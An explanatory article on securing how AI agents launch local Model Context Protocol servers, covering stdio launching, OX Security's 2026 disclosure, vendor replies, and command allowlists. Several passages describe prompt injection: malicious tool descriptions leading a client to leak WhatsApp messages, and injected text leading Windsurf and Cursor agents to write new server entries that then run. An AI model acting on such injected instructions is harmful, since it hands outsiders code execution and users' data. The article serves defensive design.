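# Securing the link between AI agents and local programs: launch restrictions, sandboxing, user consent and unsafe modes

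## How an agent starts a local program and calls its tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting applications built on language models to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in November 2024. A language model only produces text, so it needs an application to act on a computer. The application recognises a request in the model's text, has another program do the work, and returns the result to the model. The model and application together form an agent. MCP gives the requests a common form, so a file-search program written once works with every application that follows the standard. In July 2026, the MCP project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

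The program that does the work can run on a remote machine or on the user's own computer. If it runs on the user's computer, the application usually starts it. This is convenient, but it means that a line in a settings file becomes a running program with access to the user's files. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide for organisations that adopt the protocol, judged that the protocol had spread faster than its security model had developed.

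### A file server as an example

Suppose someone wants Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, to sort a folder of reports. Model Context Protocol's *Connect to local MCP servers* does this with the Filesystem Server, a small program that can read, create, move and search for files. Claude Desktop is the client, which uses the protocol on the user's behalf. The Filesystem Server is called a server because it answers requests, even though it runs on the same laptop. Each action it offers, such as moving a file, is a tool with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that lists the accepted inputs.

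Client and server exchange messages over a transport. The local transport is stdio (standard input and output), the text channels that every ordinary program has. Most developers get the transport code from an SDK, a library that implements the protocol. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a measurement study of MCP servers, also distinguishes the application (the "host") from the connector inside it (the "client"). The distinction matters little for security because the connector runs inside the application and has the same rights.

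To add the server, the user edits a configuration file. Adapted from the tutorial, the entry looks like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "reports": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem",
               "/Users/maria/Reports"]
    }
  }
}
```

The `command` and `args` together form the launch command. The executable is `npx`, a utility that comes with the JavaScript runtime Node.js and runs software packages, installing them first if necessary. The `-y` approves installation in advance. The next arguments are the package's name and the folder that Maria wants the server to work in. The entry gives no version number, so the file alone does not determine which code will run.

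### From configuration to running process

When Claude Desktop starts, it reads the file and passes each entry to its MCP library. An advisory from the security company Cantina reproduces the relevant code from the official Python and TypeScript SDKs. Both SDKs take an executable, a list of arguments, optional environment variables and a working directory, and pass them to the operating system to create a process. The TypeScript version explicitly disables the shell, the interpreter that normally reads typed commands, so punctuation that a shell would treat as the start of another command reaches the program as plain text. This prevents one kind of command injection, but it does not limit which executable the entry may name.

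The operating system then runs the server as a child process, with the client that started it as the parent. The client is connected to the server's input and output channels. Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client writes one message per line to the server's input and reads one per line from its output. A separate error channel carries logs.

A process's privileges are what the operating system lets it do: which files it may open, which network connections it may make, and which other programs it may start. A child process normally runs under the same user account as its parent, and so has the same privileges. The tutorial warns users that the server can perform any file operation they could perform by hand. The folder in Maria's entry, `/Users/maria/Reports`, is only an argument passed to the program, and the operating system does not enforce it as a boundary. The Filesystem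 Server's own code keeps it within that folder, but another program could be given the same argument and ignore it.

Environment variables often hold passwords and access keys, so it matters which ones a local server receives. Padilla writes that local servers inherit the client's environment, but the SDK code that Cantina quotes passes only a default set of variables and those in the configuration entry. ExMCP, an unofficial library for the Elixir language, passes only a short list unless a developer asks for the full environment. An SDK can therefore keep some secrets from a child process fairly easily, but limiting variables doesn't protect secrets in files, which the child can read itself.

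Arbitrary command execution (or arbitrary code execution) is the ability to make a computer run whatever one chooses. Stdio provides this ability by design, and Maria uses it when she picks a file server. It becomes a vulnerability when someone else chooses what runs. Cantina quotes the protocol maintainers' meeting notes of March 2026: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." In Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the maintainers add that a malicious server already has code execution because it is being run, and that the SDK's stdio transport "is not a sandbox", meaning it does not confine programs. Their decision to leave the matter there became the subject of a public dispute in 2026.

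### The program runs before the protocol begins

Once the process is running, the client and server must agree on how to communicate. Until recently, every connection opened with a handshake in which the client sent an `initialize` message with its protocol version and capabilities, and the server replied with its own. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the revision of 28 July 2026 removed this handshake. Each request now includes the protocol version, and the server accepts or rejects each request individually. A client can send an optional `server/discover` query to find out in advance what a server supports.

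Designers will meet both schemes for some time. Anthropic announced in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that it was rolling out the new revision across its products. But the official TypeScript SDK still opens with `initialize` by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*. A client that supports only one scheme cannot work with a server that supports only the other, and the compatibility table in Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) lists both pairings as failures.

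For security, the timing of such a failure matters more than its cause, because the client must start the program before it can get a reply to `initialize`, `server/discover` or the first ordinary request. If the entry names a script that empties a temporary folder instead of an MCP server, the client runs the script, gets no valid reply to its opening message, and reports that the connection failed, even though the script has emptied the folder. A user who sees "could not connect" may reasonably think that nothing happened, but the program ran with all of the user's privileges. With `npx`, the package may also have been installed.

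In its automatic mode, the TypeScript SDK launches a stdio server twice for one connection. It first starts a short-lived copy, sends the query to find out which scheme the server uses, discards the copy's error output and shuts it down. It then starts the copy it will use. The SDK uses a separate copy for the query because some older servers, including those built with the official Rust SDK, exit if the first message they receive is anything but `initialize`. A developer can also "pin" the new revision so that the client refuses anything older, but the client still has to run a server to learn that it is too old. The SDK's documentation advises against automatic mode as the default for command-line tools that start a server on every use, because of the extra process and the possible delay.

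Launches also repeat for routine reasons. Claude Desktop starts its configured servers every time it opens, and the stdio rules call for clients to restart a server that exits unexpectedly. Someone who approves a launch command has therefore, in practice, approved an open-ended series of runs. If the command fetches an unpinned package, those runs may execute different code.

A check meant to keep a program from running must happen before the client asks the operating system to create the process. Version negotiation comes too late, and it only establishes that the two programs use the same protocol version. The name a server reports for itself is not even guaranteed to be unique, according to the specification in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

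### Listing and calling tools

Once the server is running, the client sends `tools/list` and receives the names, descriptions and input schemas of the available tools. It gives these to the model along with the question from the user, Maria, who wants to know which of her reports date from last year. The model chooses a tool for listing a folder's contents and supplies the arguments. The client sends this request to the server as a `tools/call` message, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. The client passes the result to the model, which may answer Maria or request another call.

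The specification recommends that developers always let a person deny a tool call, and that clients show the inputs before sending them. In the tutorial, Claude Desktop asks for approval before every file operation. MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level, according to its own documentation, which the NSA's analysts cite.

Even a client that follows every recommendation controls only what passes through it. It can hold back a `tools/call` message until the user clicks "allow", but the server is an ordinary program that can open files or contact other computers without a message from the client. If its code does these things on startup or on a timer, no dialog appears because there is no call to approve. Call approval protects the user when a model makes the wrong call to a trustworthy server, but it offers very little protection against a malicious one.

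Servers may attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves, and clients must treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server. The tool list may also change while the server runs. The NSA's analysts complain that a server users have already approved can often gain new abilities without users being asked again.

Tool descriptions and tool results also create a risk, because the model reads both and has no dependable way to tell material it should read from instructions it should follow. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider puts instructions into something the model will read, and the model acts on them as though they came from the user. A stranger could put such instructions in a report sent to Maria, and would need no access to her laptop, only for the model to open the file. Tool descriptions carry the same risk because, as Padilla notes, agents read them as trusted context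 before they fill in the arguments of a call. The NSA's guide describes a demonstration in which a malicious server's tool descriptions led a client to expose WhatsApp messages that it could reach through a different, trusted server.

### Servers reached over HTTP

The other standard transport works like a web service. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) specifies that the server is an independent process that is already running, and that the client sends each message to its web address. The client's configuration contains that address instead of a command like the one in Maria's, so connecting does not by itself start a program on her laptop. A bad entry can still send her data to the wrong party, and the server's response can still contain a prompt injection.

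Any program that can reach an HTTP server's address can try to communicate with it, whereas only the parent process holds a stdio server's channels. The specification therefore requires HTTP servers to check the `Origin` header, which shows what website a request came from, so that a page open in the user's browser cannot control a server on the same computer without the user's knowledge. It also recommends that local servers accept connections only from their own machine and that all servers authenticate their callers, but many do not. Padilla tested 414 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, the usual login standard for such services. The share among all MCP servers may be lower, because servers that reject unknown callers are harder to find and test.

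Stdio protects a local server from other programs but does not protect the computer from the server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends stdio for local servers because it limits access to the client alone, and also lists arbitrary code execution among the risks of local servers. The previous revision of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), asked clients to support stdio whenever possible. If the server uses HTTP on the user's own machine instead, somebody still has to start it, by hand or through another program, so the decision to launch it is made outside the client.

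### Two decisions, four sources of influence

A designer therefore has to protect two decisions, and different people can influence each one. The first is which executable may start, with which arguments and environment, and from what source. The second is what a server may do once it is running, both in response to the client's calls and independently of them.

| Who | Influence on what may start | Influence on what a started server may do |
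|---|---|---|
| The user | Edits the configuration, approves an installation | Allows or denies calls, chooses which folders and keys to hand over |
| The author of a project's configuration | Can propose a launch command to everyone who opens the project, if the client reads settings from project folders | Sets the arguments and variables that the server receives |
| The server's publisher | Writes the code behind the command, and can change it in a later version | Writes the tool descriptions and determines everything the process does by itself |
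| Outsiders, through prompt injection | None, unless the model's output can reach the configuration | Can steer which calls the model requests |

The exception in the last row has occurred in practice. Cantina describes an advisory from the maker of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Injected text could lead the agent to write a new server entry into the editor's own MCP configuration, and the editor would then start that server. Writing a file is an ordinary call for a coding agent, but this call led to a launch because of where the file was. Cursor fixed this by requiring the user's approval before the agent could write such files.

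Cantina sells reviews of this kind of flaw, so it has a reason to find the problem everywhere, but its account of the conditions is useful to designers. It says the flaw requires three conditions: some part of the product accepts a launch command, untrusted input can reach that part, and the client runs the result with meaningful privileges. Designers can't remove the first condition without giving up local servers that the client starts. They can address the second by controlling who can write the command, and the third by reducing what the process can reach.

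## Who should provide the protection: protocol, SDK, application or operating system

The SDK or the application that calls it could check the launch command, and the protocol's specification could require this check. The operating system can also limit what the program can access once it is running.

Who should provide the protection became a public dispute on 15 April 2026, when OX Security published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. The company sells tools that check software for weaknesses, and it announced new detection features for MCP along with the research. It described the way the official SDKs start local servers as a critical vulnerability at the core of the protocol. Anthropic had declined to change the design.

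### What OX Security tested and found

The researchers looked for products in which an outsider could supply the launch command. They examined web applications for building agents, code editors and libraries, and sent more than 30 reports to the people responsible for them. According to OX Security, they ran their own commands on six live platforms.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts the flaws into four families. The company's summary also lists four, but it has harmful registry listings where the advisory has hidden configuration options, which makes five. The table shows where each product with a CVE number belongs. (CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the public catalogue of known software flaws.)

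| How an outsider's command could reach the launcher | Products and CVE numbers |
|---|---|
| A configuration screen or interface accepted any command | GPT Researcher (CVE-2025-65720), LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623), Agent Zero (CVE-2026-30624), LangBot (CVE-2026-54449), Fay (CVE-2026-30618), Bisheng (CVE-2026-33224), Jaaz (CVE-2026-30616), Langchain-Chatchat (CVE-2026-30617) |
| The application permitted only certain programs, but some of those could run other commands | Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625), Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) |
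| Prompt injection led the agent to edit the MCP configuration | Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615) |
| The screen offered only remote servers, but the code behind it still accepted stdio | DocsGPT (CVE-2026-26015) |
| A registry listing contained a harmful command | None |

All twelve numbers are assigned to products built on MCP, and none to the protocol or its SDKs. The company's summary lists Bisheng and Jaaz under the same number, but the advisory lists Jaaz under a separate one.

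The products with an open configuration screen differed in how exposed they were. LiteLLM, a gateway to many language models, required a login. Bisheng also required one but let anyone register. LangFlow, an agent-building tool that IBM owns, let visitors reach the configuration without logging in. The LangFlow flaw has no CVE number, although OX Security rates it as critical and lists every version as affected. According to OX Security, LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT have issued fixes. Upsonic's developers added a warning.

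Windsurf was the only code editor in which an injected instruction could launch a local program without any action by the user. Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot required at least one approval before the agent could change the MCP configuration. OX Security still counts them as vulnerable because a user may approve the edit without knowing what is in it. Their makers disagree, arguing that the user approved the edit.

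Accounts differ on when the researchers first raised the issue. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes the company's full report, dates the first contact with Anthropic to 7 January 2026, 98 days before publication. According to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026), the researchers raised the issue repeatedly from November 2025. The January date is better supported because it comes from the report itself and fits the company's statement that it told LangFlow on 11 January (LangFlow's maintainers acknowledged the problem directly only on 18 March). The "2025" in GPT Researcher's CVE number suggests that reports about individual products may have begun earlier, which could explain the November date.

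### Where the headline figures came from

OX Security began its announcement by citing more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Only the server figure comes from finding actual machines.

The download figure seems to be the sum of three counts given by flyingpenguin: 73 million for the official Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a popular framework for writing MCP software. These total 152 million. But LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the SDK, so installing either one can also download the SDK and be counted twice. Download counts also rise whenever an automated build fetches a package again or a developer updates it. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that the Python and TypeScript SDKs had each passed a billion total downloads by July 2026, which together is more than the number of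 computers running MCP.

Download figures don't measure how many systems are exploitable, and neither would an exact count of installations. Under Cantina's conditions, the flaw can be exploited only if untrusted input reaches the launch command. Many people download an SDK to write a server, which launches nothing, and others build clients whose launch commands are fixed in the source code.

The 7,000 figure rests on 7,374 results from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. ("Server" here means a machine running an affected application, which in MCP's terms is usually the client.) Such a search can show that a machine responds and what software it runs, but not whether a stranger could get past the login or whether the owner has installed a fix. flyingpenguin writes that the researchers "took over thousands of public servers", but the company itself claims six platforms.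 The 915 public installations of LangFlow are probably the best-supported part of the figure, because LangFlow did not require a login.

*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites a larger count, from a scan by the company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April. The scan counted servers that use MCP over a network, and many of them may never start a local program.

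Sources disagree on what the estimate of 200,000 measures. OX Security gives it as an upper limit on vulnerable instances, while the newsletter Ninzaverse presents it as a minimum number of further exposed servers that nobody has indexed yet. OX Security does not explain in its web posts how it got from 7,374 to a number 27 times as large. Tech Newsday nevertheless reported that attackers could take control of as many as 200,000 servers. Designers don't need the figure, because the twelve product flaws are enough to show that the mistake is common.

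### What OX proposed

The company wants the SDKs to stop accepting arbitrary commands by default and proposed several ways to do this. Manifest-only execution would let an application start only servers that a developer had already described in a fixed file. A command allowlist in the SDK would block programs outside an approved set. A "dangerous mode" would allow free-form commands only if the developer set a flag naming the risk. Registries would have to verify publishers and require a signed statement of what each server needs to access. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* also lists deprecating unsanitised stdio connections and sandboxing commands at the protocol level.

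OX Security says its suggestion to Anthropic was more modest. Either developers would define the permitted commands and let users choose among them, or the SDK would add the flag.

The company calls an allowlist in the SDKs "a single protocol-level change" that would protect every downstream project at once. This confuses the protocol with the SDKs, which are only one way to implement it. A new SDK default protects an application only after its developers upgrade, and it does not protect clients built on unofficial libraries such as ExMCP. "Protocol-level sandboxing" would also require work outside the protocol. The specification could require a client to confine its servers, but the operating system would have to enforce this, and the client's developers would have to set it up differently on Windows, macOS and Linux.

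### How the vendors replied

Anthropic told the researchers that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default", according to flyingpenguin. The author of that site is a harsh critic of the company and promotes their own gateway as the remedy. Anthropic's claim has some basis, since the SDK code includes precautions with the shell and environment variables, but the complaint was about which programs may start.

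LangChain, which makes a widely used framework for language-model applications, replied that it is "the responsibility of the application author to validate and sanitize inputs". FastMCP replied, "We don't consider this a vulnerability", because the specification calls for the client to start a subprocess. The replies quoted for the two coding tools are shorter and may be summaries. Google's reply about Gemini CLI was "Known issue, no CVE, no fix planned near-term", and Cursor replied that the user must accept the edit to the configuration file. bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that Microsoft also called the behaviour expected. It summarises the vendors' case as an argument for flexibility, in which a universal standard should not restrict what developers can run.

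Some vendors told the researchers that the code already ran in a sandbox such as a Docker container, where it could not reach other users' data. OX Security agrees, but objects that an intruder could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic. That would harm whoever pays for the computing, but it is much less serious than the threat in the headline, the theft of credentials and databases.

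After the first report, Anthropic changed its security guidance to recommend using stdio adapters "with caution", as flyingpenguin and SecurityWeek note. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol are more explicit in its current security policy. They write that the stdio transport is not a sandbox and that the SDK does not defend either side of a stdio connection against the other, since a malicious client also has full control over the server it started. They do not accept a security report if the flaw only lets one side crash or overload the other. They do accept one if outsiders can reach the same code over a remote transport, or if the flaw lets a program escape from a sandbox. Under the policy, anyone who runs a server with reduced privileges is "responsible for enforcing isolation at that boundary".

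This passage covers attacks between a client and a server. In most of the cases in the table, the attacker is a third party, either a visitor to a web application or the author of a poisoned web page, who chooses the command before any server exists. For these cases, the maintainers give the same answer as LangChain, that the application must keep such people away from the launcher.

The maintainers have applied that rule to their own software. MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers under development, accepted unverified input that could lead to code execution. Other researchers reported this flaw in 2025, and OX Security lists it among those with the same cause as its own findings. It received a CVE number, and the fix came in Inspector version 0.14.1, according to NSA analysts. So the maintainers treat untrusted input to a launch command as a vulnerability in the application.

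### What an SDK can and cannot judge

The best argument for the maintainers is that a launcher has to launch something, and the SDK has no information about who chose it. These two calls to the Python SDK use the same function:

```python
# The developer chose the program when writing the application.
StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["report_server.py"])

# Whoever filled in the web form chose the program.
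StdioServerParameters(command=form["command"], args=form["args"])
```

If someone types `python` and `report_server.py` into the form, the SDK receives the same values as it would if the developer had fixed them in the code. Only the application has information about where they came from. This also complicates the proposed flag for "dynamic" arguments, because nothing marks a value as dynamic by the time it reaches the SDK. In OX Security's published example, the developer sets the flag on a command that is fixed in the code.

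Ben Hirschberg, chief technology officer of ARMO, another security vendor, replied to the report in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (2026). ARMO has an interest in the matter because his recommendations include runtime monitoring of processes. Hirschberg accepts that the product flaws are real but objects to calling the design itself a flaw. Configuration files that specify a command to run are common in software development. Jupyter, a notebook program used in data analysis, has read such files since about 2015 and starts whatever program they name. Some development tools run a project's command on the user's computer as soon as the user opens the folder.

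He uses Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, to show the difference between a vulnerability and normal behaviour. Git runs scripts that it finds in a certain folder, and developers rely on this. In 2024, a vulnerability let a specially made repository place its own script in that folder when someone copied the repository. The flaw was that an outsider could add a script, while running scripts from the folder remained normal behaviour. This distinction fits OX's findings well, because every product in the table gave outsiders a path to the launcher, and closing that path fixes the product without changing MCP.

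Hirschberg's comparison is less convincing about how well MCP protects users. He rates its protection as medium because a user must approve each server and restart the client. Those steps come from Claude Desktop and Cursor rather than the SDK, and a web application such as LangFlow had no equivalent. He also concedes that the designers of older tools assumed a person would review a configuration file before anything ran it, whereas an agent can now write the file itself after reading a malicious web page.

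His own examples also show that a familiar design can do great harm. The package manager npm runs installation scripts by default, and a worm called Shai-Hulud used them to spread through more than 795 packages in September and November 2025. He recommends switching to package managers that run such scripts only for packages on a trusted list. These tools can still run scripts, but their developers changed the default, which is close to what OX is asking of the MCP SDKs.

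### What a shared default would still achieve

Unconnected teams made the same mistake in many products. bdtechtalks points out that many people who build on MCP are not security engineers, so some will omit the check if it is left to them. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads the research team at OX, argued there that the protocol could "block arbitrary commands by default" and remain useful if developers could re-enable them with a plainly named flag. An SDK could do this without distinguishing trusted from untrusted input, because it would only have to make developers take a decision that is now easy to overlook.

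How much this would help depends on the product. It would have helped most in DocsGPT, whose screen offered only remote servers. Its developers would have had no reason to allow arbitrary local commands there, so the SDK would have refused the hidden request. In LangFlow the feature was deliberate, and the developers would probably have set the flag to make it work. The flag might have prompted them to require a login for the feature, or they might have copied the line from a tutorial without thinking about it.

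The default would do nothing for Maria's file server. Claude Desktop exists partly to let people add servers of their choice, so its developers would have to enable free-form commands for everyone. The default would not fix Windsurf's weakness either. Windsurf's agent could edit the configuration file, and an SDK that receives a command from that file cannot determine whether Maria or the agent wrote it.

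Flowise's developers knew about the risk and permitted only certain programs, but researchers got around the restriction in a single step. OX Security takes this as evidence that filters in individual applications are not enough. That is a fair conclusion, and one well-tested check in an SDK would be better than dozens of improvised ones. But the result also counts against OX Security's own allowlist proposal. Flowise's restriction failed because a permitted program could run other commands, and an SDK that approved the same programs by name would have the same gap. Manifest-only execution is better because it fixes both the program and its arguments.

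The change would break any application that now builds its launch commands at run time when its developers upgraded, until they set the flag or wrote a manifest. Some developers would stay on the old version. This disruption is reasonable for web applications with many users, where a stranger's command runs on someone else's machine. A desktop client would gain very little from the change, and its designers should focus on protecting the configuration file and confining the server.

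MCP's original use helps to explain why the SDKs have no such default. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts the protocol, MCP was designed for a single application, such as Claude Desktop, to communicate with a local process over stdio. The person who writes the configuration in that case usually owns the computer. Developers then put the same launcher behind web pages, where the person who writes the configuration is not the computer's owner.

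### What falls to applications and the operating system

The NSA published its guidance in May 2026, a month after the disclosure. Its analysts found MCP's security "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees", and they meant much more than launching programs. The protocol also leaves it to implementers to link a session to an identity, check the structure of incoming data and keep useful logs, and many do none of this. The analysts say secure defaults require, among other things, clearer protocol specifications as well as better coding, so their finding does not endorse the maintainers' view that this arrangement should continue.

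An organisation that adopts MCP cannot wait for that. The guidance recommends treating every tool execution as potentially high-risk and isolating it with the operating system's own mechanisms. It also recommends running a local server when private data is involved, to reduce leaks. That is a good reason to keep stdio launching, since a company that replaced all its local servers with remote ones would send more of its data elsewhere.

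Confinement by the operating system works even if a check on the command was wrong. An outsider who gets a program started inside a tight sandbox still can't read Maria's other folders. But the operating system has no information about what a particular server is for. Only the application's developer, the server's publisher or Maria herself can decide that the file server needs `/Users/maria/Reports` and no network. The application also has to request the sandbox before it starts the program. In practice, then, the application has to do most of the work, whichever layer enforces the restrictions. OX Security also recommends measures of this kind to its readers: keeping sensitive services off the public internet, letting outside input select only pre-configured commands, and running MCP services in a sandbox.

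### What the revision of 28 July 2026 changed

Three months after the disclosure, the maintainers published the largest revision of the protocol so far, but it did not restrict local launching. In the Model Context Protocol page on stdio, the client still launches the server as a subprocess, as in Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025). The page contains no allowlist or manifest, and it does not require a sandbox or the user's consent.

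The security changes in the revision concern remote servers. For example, a client must now tie its credentials to the authorization server that issued them and may not reuse them with another. The list of changes from Model Context Protocol also deprecates several features, but not stdio. One deprecated feature, Roots, let a client tell a server which folders to work in. The maintainers suggest passing folders through the server's configuration or the tool's inputs instead. Maria's entry already does this, and the revision does nothing more to enforce that boundary.

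The network company Akamai found that the revision removes some risks in the protocol but leaves more of the security to developers and platform operators, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026). Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, reached a similar view in September. Both were writing about the removal of sessions and about interactive pages inside AI applications, so their criticism doesn't bear directly on launching local programs, though it suggests that the maintainers are not moving towards stronger guarantees in the protocol itself.

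The message format used for stdio also works over other local channels, such as Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. The Model Context Protocol now recommends that custom transports reuse this format. A separate, tightly restricted service could therefore start the servers, and the client would only connect to them, so it would no longer need the ability to run arbitrary programs. However, a custom transport works only between programs that support it, so most existing clients would need changes to use such a server.

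The published documents show no shift in the maintainers' position since January. They have described the risk more openly in the cautionary guidance and the security policy, but they have not changed the launcher. If they deprecated unrestricted stdio, the policy they adopted with the July revision would require them to wait at least twelve months before removing it. An SDK's developers could add a safer default sooner, since that needs no change to the specification. Until the maintainers or SDK developers make such a change, an application that accepts launch commands has to supply its own restrictions.

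## Restricting which commands can be launched

An application can restrict launch commands to different degrees. The options below run from loosest to strictest.

| Restriction | What the application compares | When | Who may change the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any command | Nothing | Never | Anyone who can write the configuration |
| Allowlist of executables | The program's name, such as `npx` | When someone saves an entry, before each start, or both | The developer, and usually whoever deploys the application |
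| Allowlist of whole commands | The program and every argument, in order | Before each start | An administrator, and also ordinary users if the client adds their lists to the administrator's |
| Preconfigured servers | An identifier that the user picks from a catalogue | When the application looks up the command | Whoever maintains the catalogue |
| Manifest-only execution | An identifier in a fixed file, which is the only source of launch commands | Before each start | Whoever may review and deploy the file |

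The first row describes the normal state of a desktop client. According to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*, anyone who runs Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can connect any server until an administrator restricts access.

An allowlist blocks every command that is not on it. A denylist blocks only the commands it lists, so whoever writes it has to think of every dangerous program in advance. The two are easy to confuse. One of OX Security's proposals to Anthropic was, in flyingpenguin's wording, "command allowlisting to block high-risk binaries by default", which describes a denylist.

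### Why arguments should be separate

All of these checks require the application to know where the program's name ends and its arguments begin. If the application passes the command to a shell as one string, the shell determines this instead, splitting the string at spaces, filling in variables and treating some punctuation as instructions. Suppose Maria keeps her files in a folder called `R&D reports`. If the name is unquoted, a Unix shell would read the `&` as the end of one command and try to run the rest as another. In command injection, an attacker deliberately uses this behaviour to run an extra command, which a check on the first word of the string would miss.

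The official SDKs keep the two separate, so the folder's name reaches the server as one argument with its ampersand and space intact. llmist's security page, *MCP Security*, says that this agent-building toolkit also refuses any command field containing spaces or shell punctuation, which forces developers to put arguments in their own field. This also rules out programs whose paths contain a space, such as any under `C:\Program Files`.

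Passing arguments separately only prevents the launcher from misreading them. The program still interprets its arguments, and some programs treat an argument as the name of another program to run. A configuration entry can also name a shell as the executable, and that shell then interprets the commands passed to it, even though the SDK did not use a shell to start it.

### Allowlists of executables

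LiteLLM, the model gateway in which OX Security found CVE-2026-30623, used to pass the command in a request straight to the SDK, and the program then ran on the machine that hosted the gateway. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) describe their company's fix in *Security Update*. LiteLLM now accepts seven names: `npx`, `uvx`, `python`, `python3`, `node`, `docker` and `deno`. It compares only the last part of a path, so `/usr/bin/python3` counts as `python3`. Whoever deploys the gateway can add names through an environment variable, which someone with access only to the configuration form cannot set.

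LiteLLM checks the command name when someone creates or edits a server, and again when it starts the server. The second check covers entries that users saved before the upgrade. The fix first appeared in nightly build 1.83.6 and then in stable release 1.83.7.

The company also restricted two preview functions to administrators. These let users test a server before saving it, which for a local server means starting it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) lists this as a separate vulnerability because anyone with a valid key for the gateway could use the previews, whatever their role. Attackers have already exploited it, according to Cybersecurity Help's *OS Command Injection in LiteLLM*. A check applied only when users save an entry would have missed the previews, since they save nothing. The reliable place for a check is the function that creates the process, because every route has to pass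 through it.

llmist permits eight names. It has `uv` and `bun` where LiteLLM has `docker`, so a server that runs in a container starts under one default list and not the other. For any other program, the developer adds `trust: true` to that server's settings or names the server in a command-line option. An exception therefore applies to one server, while LiteLLM's environment variable permits the new name for all of them. The weakness of llmist's arrangement is that the approval sits beside the command it approves. An outsider who can write the whole entry can write the approval too, so an application that builds entries from a web form must never accept that field from the form.

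Neither list does much to limit which code will run. A package runner such as `npx` fetches and runs whatever package its arguments name, an interpreter such as `python` runs whatever script it receives, and `docker` starts a container from whatever image it is given. All seven programs that LiteLLM permits are of this kind, so its list allows almost any program to run. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists Upsonic's flaw, CVE-2026-30625, as a high-severity allowlist bypass. *Scanning the Harness* (2026), a study of coding-agent configurations, found the same problem in the permissions that users give agents for shell commands. In 67 setups, 2.5% of those examined, the settings allowed unrestricted shell use or broad access to a program that can run others. For example, a rule that permits `python` with any arguments does not limit which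 Python program the agent may run.

A developer could leave runners and interpreters off the list, but this would exclude most of the servers that people want. Padilla writes that publishers distribute local servers mainly as npm packages, which users start with `npx`, or as Python packages through `pip` or `uvx`.

Another option is to keep the runners and block their dangerous arguments. WeKnora, a framework for searching and analysing documents, permitted only `npx` and `uvx` and had denylists for arguments and environment variables. NVD's *CVE-2026-30861 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that outsiders could still bypass the validation until version 0.2.10. Anyone could register an account and try this. Runners have many options and gain new ones, all outside the application developer's control.

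*security(mcp): admin allowlist for stdio MCP server commands* (pjdoland, 2026), a proposal for the JupyterLab AI extension Notebook Intelligence, offers a better remedy. Its list checks the executable and ignores the arguments, so administrators who need stricter control should write a small wrapper script that starts one particular server, and permit only that script. The list is then as strict as the script, provided that users cannot edit or replace the script. One risk is that each entry is a search pattern that matches any part of the command unless the administrator marks the pattern's beginning and end, so the entry `python` would also admit a program called `not-really-python`.

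A list of runners is still useful as a first filter because it stops an entry that names a shell directly. llmist calls its own list "a necessary mitigation, not a sufficient one". In LiteLLM's fix, limiting who may submit commands probably gives more protection than the seven-name list.

### Allowlists of whole commands

Comparing the arguments as well closes most of this gap. In Claude Code, a rule for a local server matches only if all the arguments are the same and in the same order. A rule for `npx -y server` does not match `npx server` or `npx -y server` with another option at the end. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) announced exact matching for Copilot coding tools in August.

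Entries often contain placeholders such as `${HOME}`, which the client replaces with a value from the user's environment. Restrictions need to check the command after this replacement. The VS Code documentation page *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* says that Microsoft's code editor checks commands again after filling in the variables. Claude Code fills in the placeholders in an administrator's rule from the environment in which it started and from managed settings, so a project's settings file cannot change what the rule permits. Anthropic still advises administrators to write commands out literally in rules they depend on.

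The clients differ on who can extend the allowlist. By default, Claude Code combines the administrator's allowlist with those in other settings files, including the user's own, so a user can permit more than the administrator intended. To prevent this, the administrator must also turn on `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`. In VS Code, neither users nor project files can extend an organisation's list.

Claude Code's comparison ignores environment variables, so a rule for `node server.js` matches regardless of which variables the entry sets. Anthropic warns that some of these variables change what `node` loads at startup. pjdoland's proposal refuses a fixed set of such variables for every local server, even if the administrator hasn't turned on the allowlist. This is another denylist, and pjdoland expects it to block legitimate configurations more often than the allowlist does.

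According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, a server used with the company's coding agent, Codex, must match an approved entry in both name and identity, and a local server's identity is its command. This rule is less strict than it looks, because the code in OpenAI's *Restrict MCP servers from requirements.toml* compares the executable and ignores the arguments. An entry that approves `npx` under the name `docs` would therefore permit any package that a user configures as `docs`. The rule works much better with a dedicated program, such as the `codex-mcp` in OpenAI's example.

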